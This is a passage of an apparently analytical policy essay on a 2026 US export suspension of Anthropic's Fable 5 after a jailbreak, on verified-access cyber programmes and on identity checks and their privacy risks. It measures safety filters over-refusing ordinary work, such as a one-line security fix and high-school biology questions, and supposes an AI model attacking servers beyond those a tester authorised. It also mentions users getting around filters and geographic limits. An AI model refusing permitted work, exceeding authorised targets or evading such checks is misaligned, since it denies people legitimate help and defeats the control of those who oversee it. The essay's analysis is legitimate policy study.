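Those officials would probably have given little weight to Anthropic's own score. They might have given more to a quick assessment from CAISI, which is part of Commerce, the department that issued the order. Commerce did not consult other agencies through a formal review either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

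The order is easier to defend as a temporary precaution. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Commerce could end the suspension at any time, but nobody could take back what an attacker had already learned about a flaw.

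This is a good reason to act fast, but a weaker one to act so broadly. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days, much as Fable 5 already did with nearly all biology questions. The jailbreak might have got past that block too, although the subject of a request is probably harder to disguise than its purpose. Instead, people who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security also lost access to it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it.

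The order may also discourage future reports. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. If a minor finding can take a product off the market, outside testers who profit from the product have a reason to keep quiet, and those who work for a competitor have a reason to exaggerate.

### Nationality as a condition of access

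The order covered people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which Lawfare explains treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as an export to that person's home country. A company therefore can't comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, but now it had to identify which users inside the United States were foreign. US export rules normally treat permanent residents as US persons, so Anthropic might have needed immigration records as well as passports.

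Anthropic had nothing of the kind. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that AI companies don't ask about nationality at sign-up and that users can easily fake their location. It adds that the order would not have stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

Companies started preparing to collect such records within weeks. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) presumes the change was meant to comply with the order. The change doesn't show that Anthropic has since asked ordinary users for passports, but the company can now do so without changing the policy again.

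The demand for records also extended to Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use the models, including indirectly through products such as a sales or coding tool that sends requests to Anthropic in the background. An employer following this advice would need to know the citizenship of everyone who used such a tool.

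But Commerce ended the dispute without any such check on ordinary users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of 26 June exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, so nobody had to separate those employees by nationality. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic built the new classifier and agreed to cooperate more closely. Limiting access by nationality requires identity records, but a government can restrict a powerful model in other ways.

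Approving whole organisations is less intrusive for individuals and can work for a hundred companies, but not for the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to Fable 5. It also gives officials a lot of power over who gets a new model. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that it had disclosed to the government, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress objects that the rules behind such decisions are secret and warns that a president could give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

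Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Barring foreigners gives the company more reason to loosen its filter only if foreigners' requests are malicious more often than Americans' are.

One of the legal grounds for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models' abilities. A nationality check would make this harder but might not prevent it. Such a service could still pay an American to open an account, but it would have to find one willing to risk prosecution.

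### Proposals to identify cloud and AI customers

Well before the dispute over Fable 5, the US government wanted cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Presidential orders of January 2021 and October 2023 led the Commerce Department to propose a rule on 29 January 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) recounts. The rule would give companies that rent out computing power know-your-customer duties like those of banks.

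Each company would need a written programme for finding out whether its customers and their ultimate owners are foreign, and would have to verify the identities of those who are. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would also have to report any foreigners it knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the government could forbid companies from providing certain services to some customers. A company can find foreigners only by asking everyone, so Americans would also have to give some evidence that they are American.

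Commerce does not appear to have made the rule final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as only proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a U.S. House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which would give Commerce 180 days to issue regulations on the same subject. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the 2024 rule were in force.

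Gottheimer's bill would require cloud companies to tell the intelligence agencies when a customer was linked to certain foreign entities. It would also require Commerce to report each year what share of customers were such entities and how many of those had malicious intent. If Commerce could measure this reliably, the reports would be useful evidence about whether identifying customers catches attackers.

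Neither the rule nor the bill would have given Anthropic the records it needed in June. Both apply to companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and asking Fable 5 a question doesn't involve renting infrastructure. Commerce had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used against Anthropic. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. If Congress passes the bill, the government would have a firmer legal basis for limiting access to AI models by nationality, and companies would have more reason to record who their users are.

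Other proposals from 2026 concern distillation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would allow sanctions on foreigners who copy a closed model's abilities without permission, including by getting around the owner's identity checks. The bill doesn't require owners to have such checks. It also covers copying that only breaks the owner's terms of use, so a company would gain little legal protection by adding identity checks.

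The BLADE Act would have the government publish a list of foreign entities that distil American models, then impose export controls and financial sanctions on them (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). To make the list, officials would need to trace accounts to the organisations behind them, which would be easier with better customer records.

The GUARD Act would affect ordinary users more directly, but it would require them to prove their age, not their nationality. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, it would apply to almost any AI system that answers open-ended questions, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough.

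## Looser filters for verified security professionals

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which had filters on cybersecurity. Anthropic admitted a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers to Mythos 5, which cost the same but didn't have those filters. Anthropic reported that the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress in tests of offensive hacking, although nobody in those tests tried to get around the filters.

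At first Anthropic admitted only members of Project Glasswing, which it had started in April to let organisations responsible for critical software fix flaws before attackers had equally good models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that several hundred organisations have access. The administration's list and Anthropic's additions to it total roughly 160, so the published counts either disagree or cover different things. Other security professionals had to wait for a programme they could apply to.

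### How the two programmes developed

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published in April, lists 17 firms that had joined, seven of them banks. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had admitted its first firms by May, judging by the announcements AppSec Santa (2026) lists. That summer it was free, had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos models and replaced the single level with three tiers. The table shows both programmes at the start of December, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

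| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, development of exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
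| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | Not stated | Not stated |

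Anthropic asks for more evidence at each tier. Individuals who want Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. An in-house team has to show that its employer has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

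Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

Members of all three tiers must let Anthropic retain their data, unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden to everyone. Anthropic's biology filters also still apply to members.

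### What OpenAI's tiers unlock

The company Persona runs a government ID check and further identity checks on individuals who apply to OpenAI. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Individual members need a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login credential and doesn't allow it to be copied. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September to get one, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

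OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests under each tier. OpenAI wrote the requests, which included bypassing a login and chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

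Blue made so little difference because it removed only the filters around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a Mac tool that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. A tester might want this to show a client what a thief could steal, but a thief would make the same request. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. However, the figures cover only the hardest requests, and Blue may help much more with everyday work such as malware analysis.

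Blue has since become less useful to people who want the newest models. In late November it reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone without Red. An individual who had shown a passport and bought a hardware key therefore faced the same cybersecurity filter on that model as an unverified customer.

Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on before a request gets looser treatment. This is a sensible precaution, since a security engineer doesn't need looser filters for ordinary programming. Even with Daybreak on, OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request that looks risky or ambiguous, and the model may refuse it.

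### One researcher and two testing firms

In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's programme in September after enrolling in OpenAI's. Under the current rules, an individual like Liu can get Defense Access and Daybreak Blue but can't apply for the higher tiers. Defense Access lets independent researchers analyse malware and check whether a suspected flaw is real, including for bug bounties, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access.

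Both companies have narrowed what a basic approval covers. On 2 September Anthropic approved a small firm, Fintable. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) lists basic penetration testing among the uses the company would no longer block by default. Since October new applicants have needed Red Team Access for that work. In August OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals. By November individuals could no longer apply for the Red tier, though a few had it as an exception.

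Security testing firms can reach the higher tiers. Escape, a security firm that Anthropic has admitted, says its whole platform consists of offensive tools. Admission alone covers only a firm's own research and systems. Anthropic must separately approve any service in which the firm's staff use Claude to test a client's systems, and the client may receive only finished work, such as a report.

A firm that sells software faces a tighter limit. Anthropic accepts applications for products built with Defense Access if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. A firm like Escape could therefore use Red Team Access to develop its tools before it can offer the same abilities to customers.

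SpecterOps, another security firm, was among the 17 that joined OpenAI's programme by April, and got early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed after weeks of intermittent effort. The comment is evidence that Red can help a very skilled team, but OpenAI used it to promote the model, and it doesn't show how much Red helps a typical team. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. Firms that want to build its models into services for clients can apply to OpenAI's separate partner programme.

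### The argument for differential access

Both programmes are forms of differential access, the policy of giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A model that is good at defending software will usually be good at attacking it too, so a company can't simply remove the dangerous skills.
2. Attackers will eventually get similar abilities by downloading an open model, stealing a closed one or building their own.
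3. If companies block everyone until then, defenders will face those attacks with inferior tools.
4. Companies can identify enough genuine defenders, and those defenders can keep attackers from using their access.
5. Some defenders protect many other people, as the makers of an operating system do, so even narrow access can do a lot of good.

If these hold, companies should loosen their filters for selected defenders and become more selective as models become more dangerous.

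The first premise is well supported, as the cookie tool shows. The second and third hold only on a particular timescale. If attackers already have equally good models, the filters protect little, and verified access mostly removes a handicap that the company imposed on defenders. If attackers are many years behind, defenders have less need for the strongest tools today. The policy is most valuable when attackers will catch up soon but defenders still have time to fix what they find.

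Fixing flaws may take longer than finding them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. People still have to confirm those flaws, write patches and persuade users to install them. This makes access more valuable for organisations that can fix widely used software than for those that can only find more flaws, which supports the fifth premise and Anthropic's decision to start with Glasswing.

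But a school or small hospital may have nobody who can use such a model, so Anthropic also puts it inside security products such as Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly. A product with a fixed task limits what users can get out of the model, so the company needs to know less about who they are. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws in someone else's software would also help an attacker. Anthropic says the tool is for code that the customer owns.

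The fourth premise is the weakest because it requires the companies to recognise honest people and keep malicious people from accessing their accounts.

### Legitimate work without credentials

In November a product engineer in Estonia asked Claude Code to look for easy ways to make a product more secure. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a filter stopped the work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objects to handing over an ID, accepting data retention and waiting several days for an approval that might never come. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and with its help confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the fix.

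Anthropic says people can patch known flaws without joining its programme, so if the filter blocked the fix itself, that was probably a false positive. But the engineer also wanted to find out whether published attack code would work against the product, which is close to the exploit development Anthropic blocks on purpose. The post doesn't reproduce the prompts, so readers can't tell which kind of request the filter stopped.

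The objection about data retention is only partly right, because organisations that already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal use. Anthropic also now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Still, a passport check is a lot to ask of someone who wants to finish a one-line repair. A criminal could have switched to GLM 5.3 just as easily, so in this case the filter inconvenienced an honest user without clearly preventing anything.

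Better filters can help security professionals without identity checks. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it began letting all users search for software flaws, but not write exploits. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity filters. Part of that drop came from no longer blocking searches for flaws, so it doesn't mean the classifier became 60% more accurate.

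Credentials matter more at the higher tiers. A small testing firm can satisfy one part of the application with an accreditation, a CVE credit in its own name or another of the listed proofs. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. A brilliant tester who works alone may meet none of these conditions, but newcomers can still qualify for this part by earning a CVE credit if they can find a flaw with weaker tools.

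### Insiders and stolen accounts

An insider already has the right employer and certificates. Red Team Access requires organisations to attest that they run background checks, but people with clean records can still misuse their access. The limit of 75 users per organisation reduces the number of such people. Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 approved users, and one user in 10,000 would misuse the model. The chance that at least one of the 15,000 would do so is about 78%. With ten users per organisation, it would be about 18%.

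Logs and retained data help the company investigate afterwards, and may deter an insider who knows about them. But an insider's requests can look much like the work the company approved. Neither programme requires staff to read the contract for every test, so both rely heavily on members' promises that the target's owner has agreed to the test.

The account rules offer better protection against outsiders. An attacker who tricks a user into revealing a password can't sign in without the hardware key. API keys are codes that let software use a model. Anthropic currently makes Defense Access members replace theirs at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December it will stop accepting static or long-lived keys. These measures do much less against an attacker who controls a computer where the user is already signed in, or a member who willingly lets someone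 else use the account.

Strict account security also locks out some honest users. OpenAI makes people who have lost their sign-in devices wait 48 hours to recover an account, even with a valid recovery key. If they have also lost their recovery keys, they may lose the account permanently. The 48-hour wait makes theft harder, but it would be a serious problem for an independent researcher responding to an attack.

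Identity checks can't rule out mistakes by the model itself. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it advises members to keep them away from sensitive systems and the open internet. For example, an honest tester could have permission to attack one server, but the model could go on to attack another. Reviewing the model's actions before it carries them out would do more to prevent this than checking the tester's identity again.

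### Defenders in countries the programmes don't serve

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and people in excluded regions can't qualify however good their evidence is. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, while it worked with the government to include others. Attackers can target hospitals in any country, so these limits leave some defenders with weaker tools against the same threats.

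The companies have reasons for geographic limits beyond doubts about individual applicants. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel a member to give up access. An honest security firm might be unable to refuse a demand from its own government. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

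People in excluded countries may then try to hide their location, which makes them harder to tell apart from attackers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes scientists who got around geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon. Hiding the purpose is more suspicious than hiding the location, because even an honest scientist in an excluded country would have to hide their location to use the model.

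### Why biologists have waited longer

Fable 5's biology filter was much broader than its cybersecurity filter at launch. A small outside test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model through Claude Code. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

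With only 15 questions in each subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance. The overall rate of 36% also depends on how many biology questions the test included, so it is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic. But the filter blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes, so it clearly isn't separating lessons from weapons research.

Anthropic's August update changed little for professionals. Fable 5 still sent requests on topics such as molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. The company also explained why such work is hard to separate from weapons research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

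Scientists are worse off when an Opus model answers instead of Mythos 5. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This figure reflects the scientists' judgement of the hypotheses, not how many proved correct. Anthropic has begun testing several of them in the laboratory.

Verified access has opened more slowly for biologists than for security professionals. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a scheme it set up with the US government. The scheme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens only the biology filters on Mythos 5.1.

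OpenAI limits its main biology programme to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for details of their organisation and its proposed uses, and describes a separate route to OpenAI's most capable biology models. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it also considers biosafety and security controls, and admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research.

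AI companies have good reasons to be stricter in biology. A software company can often patch a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. Laboratories also have safety controls that an AI company can ask about, while a freelance programmer may have none. But limiting access to organisations excludes independent biologists.

### Whether outsiders can check the verification

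Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people it has approved or refused, or how many approved users have misused their access. Anthropic says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews but doesn't give the number of applications. The case for a looser filter depends on verification reducing the share of attackers, and outsiders can't tell whether it does without such figures.

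Applicants can't learn much from a refusal either. If someone remains ineligible for Daybreak after verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know whether to correct a document, provide better evidence or give up. Anthropic lets people apply again after seven days. In October it also published five general reasons it might refuse an organisation, including the kind of work the organisation does and the environment it operates in, but by early December the list was no longer on the programme's page.

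OpenAI has made at least one mistake in verification. It corrected what it called a technical issue, removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, and told their owners to reapply. It apologised but did not explain what had gone wrong or how many accounts were affected. The process may have approved people without completing a required check. If so, some of them may have been attackers, and the honest ones lost access because of OpenAI's mistake.

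A company has some reason to keep its checks secret, since a forger who learns which one they failed can try to pass it next time. But it could tell applicants whether the problem was their identity document, account security, region or evidence of security work without revealing how it detects forgeries. It could also let an auditor submit a mix of genuine and fake applications and publish how many of each the company approved. That would measure how well verification distinguishes genuine applicants from fake ones, but not what approved applicants do with their access.

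## Identity checks on ordinary users and the data they create

A security professional can get a looser filter by showing OpenAI a passport, but many other people have to show a document just to use a product normally. OpenAI verifies the identity of developers who want to use some of its models, and asks ChatGPT users to prove they are adults if its software guesses that they are minors. Anthropic asks for a passport and a selfie from some Claude users whose accounts look suspicious. These checks create records about people who may have told a chatbot things they would tell few others.

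### Who has to show a document

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API. Someone at the organisation had to supply a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI didn't specify the threats, but distillation may have been one of them, since Microsoft researchers had reportedly seen people linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through the API.

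The rule has since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation and may lose access for trying to verify more. Someone who fails the check keeps their existing access but can't get the models or features that require verification.

OpenAI's software estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. An adult misjudged as a minor can keep using ChatGPT with teen protections, which restrict content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. To remove them, the adult sends a live selfie or a photo of an ID to Persona, which also runs the ID checks for Daybreak. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they verify it. The software therefore continues to analyse the behaviour of people who refuse to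 verify.

The age check is compulsory in Italy. OpenAI can deactivate the account of anyone who misses the deadline, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* The owner can recover the account through a check by the payments company Stripe, but that doesn't change their age status. An adult who wants the teen protections removed must also go through Persona.

Anthropic started its identity checks in April 2026. According to Business Today (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that they applied to "a small number of cases" in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive. In June another spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, described the checks as a way for users whom Anthropic had flagged, but not banned, to appeal. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may also have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine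 "platform integrity checks".

Anthropic then wrote the checks into a new privacy policy for its consumer plans, which it published on 8 June and put into effect on 8 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes Shihipar as saying that verification had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. The dates at least partly support this, since Anthropic published the clause four days before the government's export order.

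The policy describes verification as optional but doesn't explain what happens to users who refuse. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted in PPC Land, points out that consent is valid under EU law only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The State of AI relays a Reddit user's report of losing access to a paid plan after refusing in April. This is one report, but if Anthropic treats other users the same way, few of them have a free choice.

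### Where the documents and conversations go

An identity check can produce a picture of the document, a selfie and a face template, which is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. Anthropic's policy lists all three, along with the information printed on the document, such as the ID number. OpenAI lets people cover the ID number before they upload a document for an age check.

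| Data | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie from an OpenAI age check | Persona | Up to 7 days after the check |
| Date of birth or estimated age from that check | OpenAI | Not stated on its help page |
| Document and selfie from an Anthropic check | Persona, though Anthropic can view them | Not stated |
| Face template from an Anthropic check | Not stated | Not stated |
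| Prompts and answers on Mythos-class models | Anthropic | At least 30 days by default |
| Consumer chats that the user lets Anthropic train on | Anthropic | 5 years |

Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images from its checks. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it has users' images deleted immediately after processing, so Persona's technology is probably not the reason Anthropic hasn't published a limit. Anthropic used to promise on its help page that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but it didn't say what they were. That promise appears in both versions of the page in *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an anonymous user's comparison on Diffchecker, but Anthropic had removed it by August. Persona may still be deleting the data on the same schedule, but users now have even less information about it.

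Anthropic keeps conversations under separate rules. Its *Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. Anthropic then deletes them automatically unless it is investigating them or the law requires it to keep them. The rule made little difference to most consumers, because Anthropic could already keep a chat for up to 30 days after the user deleted it. It mattered more to businesses whose contracts had let them use earlier models without Anthropic keeping anything.

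Many of those businesses objected, particularly in regulated industries, and Anthropic worked out an alternative with more than 100 of them, including the largest US banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, describes a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data.

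It would be hard to offer individuals the same arrangement. A bank has a security team that can act on a warning about an employee, whereas a warning about a private account holder would go to the suspect. As a result, a bank's employee can use Fable 5 with more privacy than someone who pays for it at home.

Anthropic also promises users that it doesn't train models on their identity data. There is no evidence that it does, but the promise doesn't cover conversations. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic first separates these conversations from the user's ID, but it may reconnect them to enforce its rules. Suspicious activity can trigger an identity check, so people who have to show a passport are more likely than others to have had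 their chats used this way.

### What a legal name adds to the record

Even without seeing an identity document, AI companies often have a user's email address, device information and, for subscribers, payment details. If someone pays by card under their own name, an identity check mostly confirms what the company could already have worked out. It reveals much more about someone who uses a free account with a pseudonym and a new email address.

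Suppose a user has spent a year asking about a sexually transmitted infection, how to leave a violent partner and whether it is safe to join a protest. Anthropic then flags the account for an unrelated reason and asks for a passport. The check links the user's legal name to every conversation still stored in the account, including those from months earlier, when the user thought they were anonymous. They might not have asked those questions if they had known this could happen.

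Unlike most pseudonyms, a legal name and date of birth also match the records of employers, courts and border officials. People can abandon an email address after a leak, but they can't easily change their name and can't change their date of birth at all.

How long a person stays connected to their chats depends on the design of the check. In an age check, OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the ID, and Persona deletes the images within a week. If both companies do as they promise, neither can later use those images to look up the person's name. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems either, but its staff can open the record on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. With Anthropic's check, the connection therefore lasts as long as Persona keeps the record.

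### Breaches

In 2025 attackers broke into a customer-support system run by an outside company and obtained government IDs, selfies and other sensitive information belonging to roughly 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord. The victims included people who had appealed against a decision about their age, according to Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025). Discord had been handling their documents through its general support-ticket system, and has since moved to specialist vendors.

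Anthropic avoids the mistake of collecting passports in support tickets by having its staff review appeals on Persona's platform. But an attacker who took over the account of an employee with access might still be able to see some of the images.

The Discord case also shows why it isn't very reassuring that Anthropic checks only a small subset of its users. The breach affected 70,000 people, though they were only about 0.035% of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. Anthropic has tens of millions of monthly users and hasn't said how many have had to verify their identity.

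Persona also had a security failure, though a less serious one, in February 2026. Researchers found 2,456 of its files, containing the code for part of its software, openly accessible on a server authorised for US government work. Persona replied that the domain had never had federal customers and held "zero customer data", according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. One of the researchers, celeste, told Persona's chief executive that this was still far worse than a mistake on a forgotten test server. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone's passport leaked.

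Fortune (2026) reports that the code showed Persona's software can run 269 different checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for negative press coverage. Persona's customers choose different services, so the list doesn't show which checks OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

Another vendor, IDScan, had a breach in September. A dark-web marketplace offered scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, and IDScan confirmed that an intruder may have copied customers' data. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, found that the company had instructed search engines not to list its notice of the breach. IDScan later reported in a filing that 13 million people were affected, according to Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, which is more than 180 times the number in the Discord breach.

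Anthropic's reply that Persona, not Anthropic, holds the images is only partly convincing. Someone who breaks into Anthropic's servers won't find passport images stored with the chats. But a vendor with many customers collects documents from all of them, which makes it a more valuable target than any one customer. Whichever company holds the images, deleting them quickly limits what a thief can copy.

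### Governments and courts

Governments ask AI companies for user data much more often than they did two years ago. OpenAI reports receiving 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for the first half of 2026 that add up to 794. User growth probably explains part of the increase. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts, so an ordinary user's risk was tiny. The risk would be higher for a journalist or an activist whom a government already wanted to investigate.

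Anthropic received no government requests for data in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half, and it provided some data in nine of those cases. Both periods were before it began asking users for identity documents, so the figures can't show whether governments want those documents.

The figures do separate requests for the content of conversations from requests for basic account information, such as a name or email address. Anthropic explains that under US law the first may require a search warrant, while a subpoena can be enough for the second. An investigator who already has a worrying conversation, perhaps from a seized phone, could use a subpoena to find out who owns the account. The answer may be useless if the owner registered under a false name, but the company may be able to give a reliable one if the owner has passed an identity check.

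Anthropic promises on its help page to share verification data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only when valid legal process requires it. Its privacy policy is looser, allowing Anthropic to give personal data to governments or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, stop illegal activity or enforce its own terms. The previous policy was also broad, allowing disclosure to "assist in investigations", so the new wording may not have changed much in practice. But a user who reads only the help page would expect more protection than the policy gives. OpenAI (2026) discloses data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in emergencies where someone could die or be seriously injured.

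Private parties can also seek the data. In a divorce, for instance, one spouse might want to prove that the other wrote a certain message. A verified name would make it harder for the other spouse to deny owning the account. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for civil subpoenas and tells users before it discloses anything, where the law allows.

### Self-censorship

People may avoid some questions if they think someone could trace them. The best-known evidence comes from studies of online behavior before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism before and after the news. Views had been rising, but they dropped immediately and then continued to fall. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex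 Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found that people made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal, so these studies suggest that surveillance discourages innocent curiosity as well as crime. They are weaker evidence about identity checks, because Wikipedia's readers didn't have to prove who they were and were reacting to weeks of alarming headlines about spying. Public interest in terrorism also rises and falls for other reasons. The studies make it likely that some people would ask a chatbot fewer sensitive questions after showing it an identity document, but they don't show how many people would.

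Some people would stop using the product. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a user who threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. People who make such threats may not follow through, and the article doesn't report how many did.

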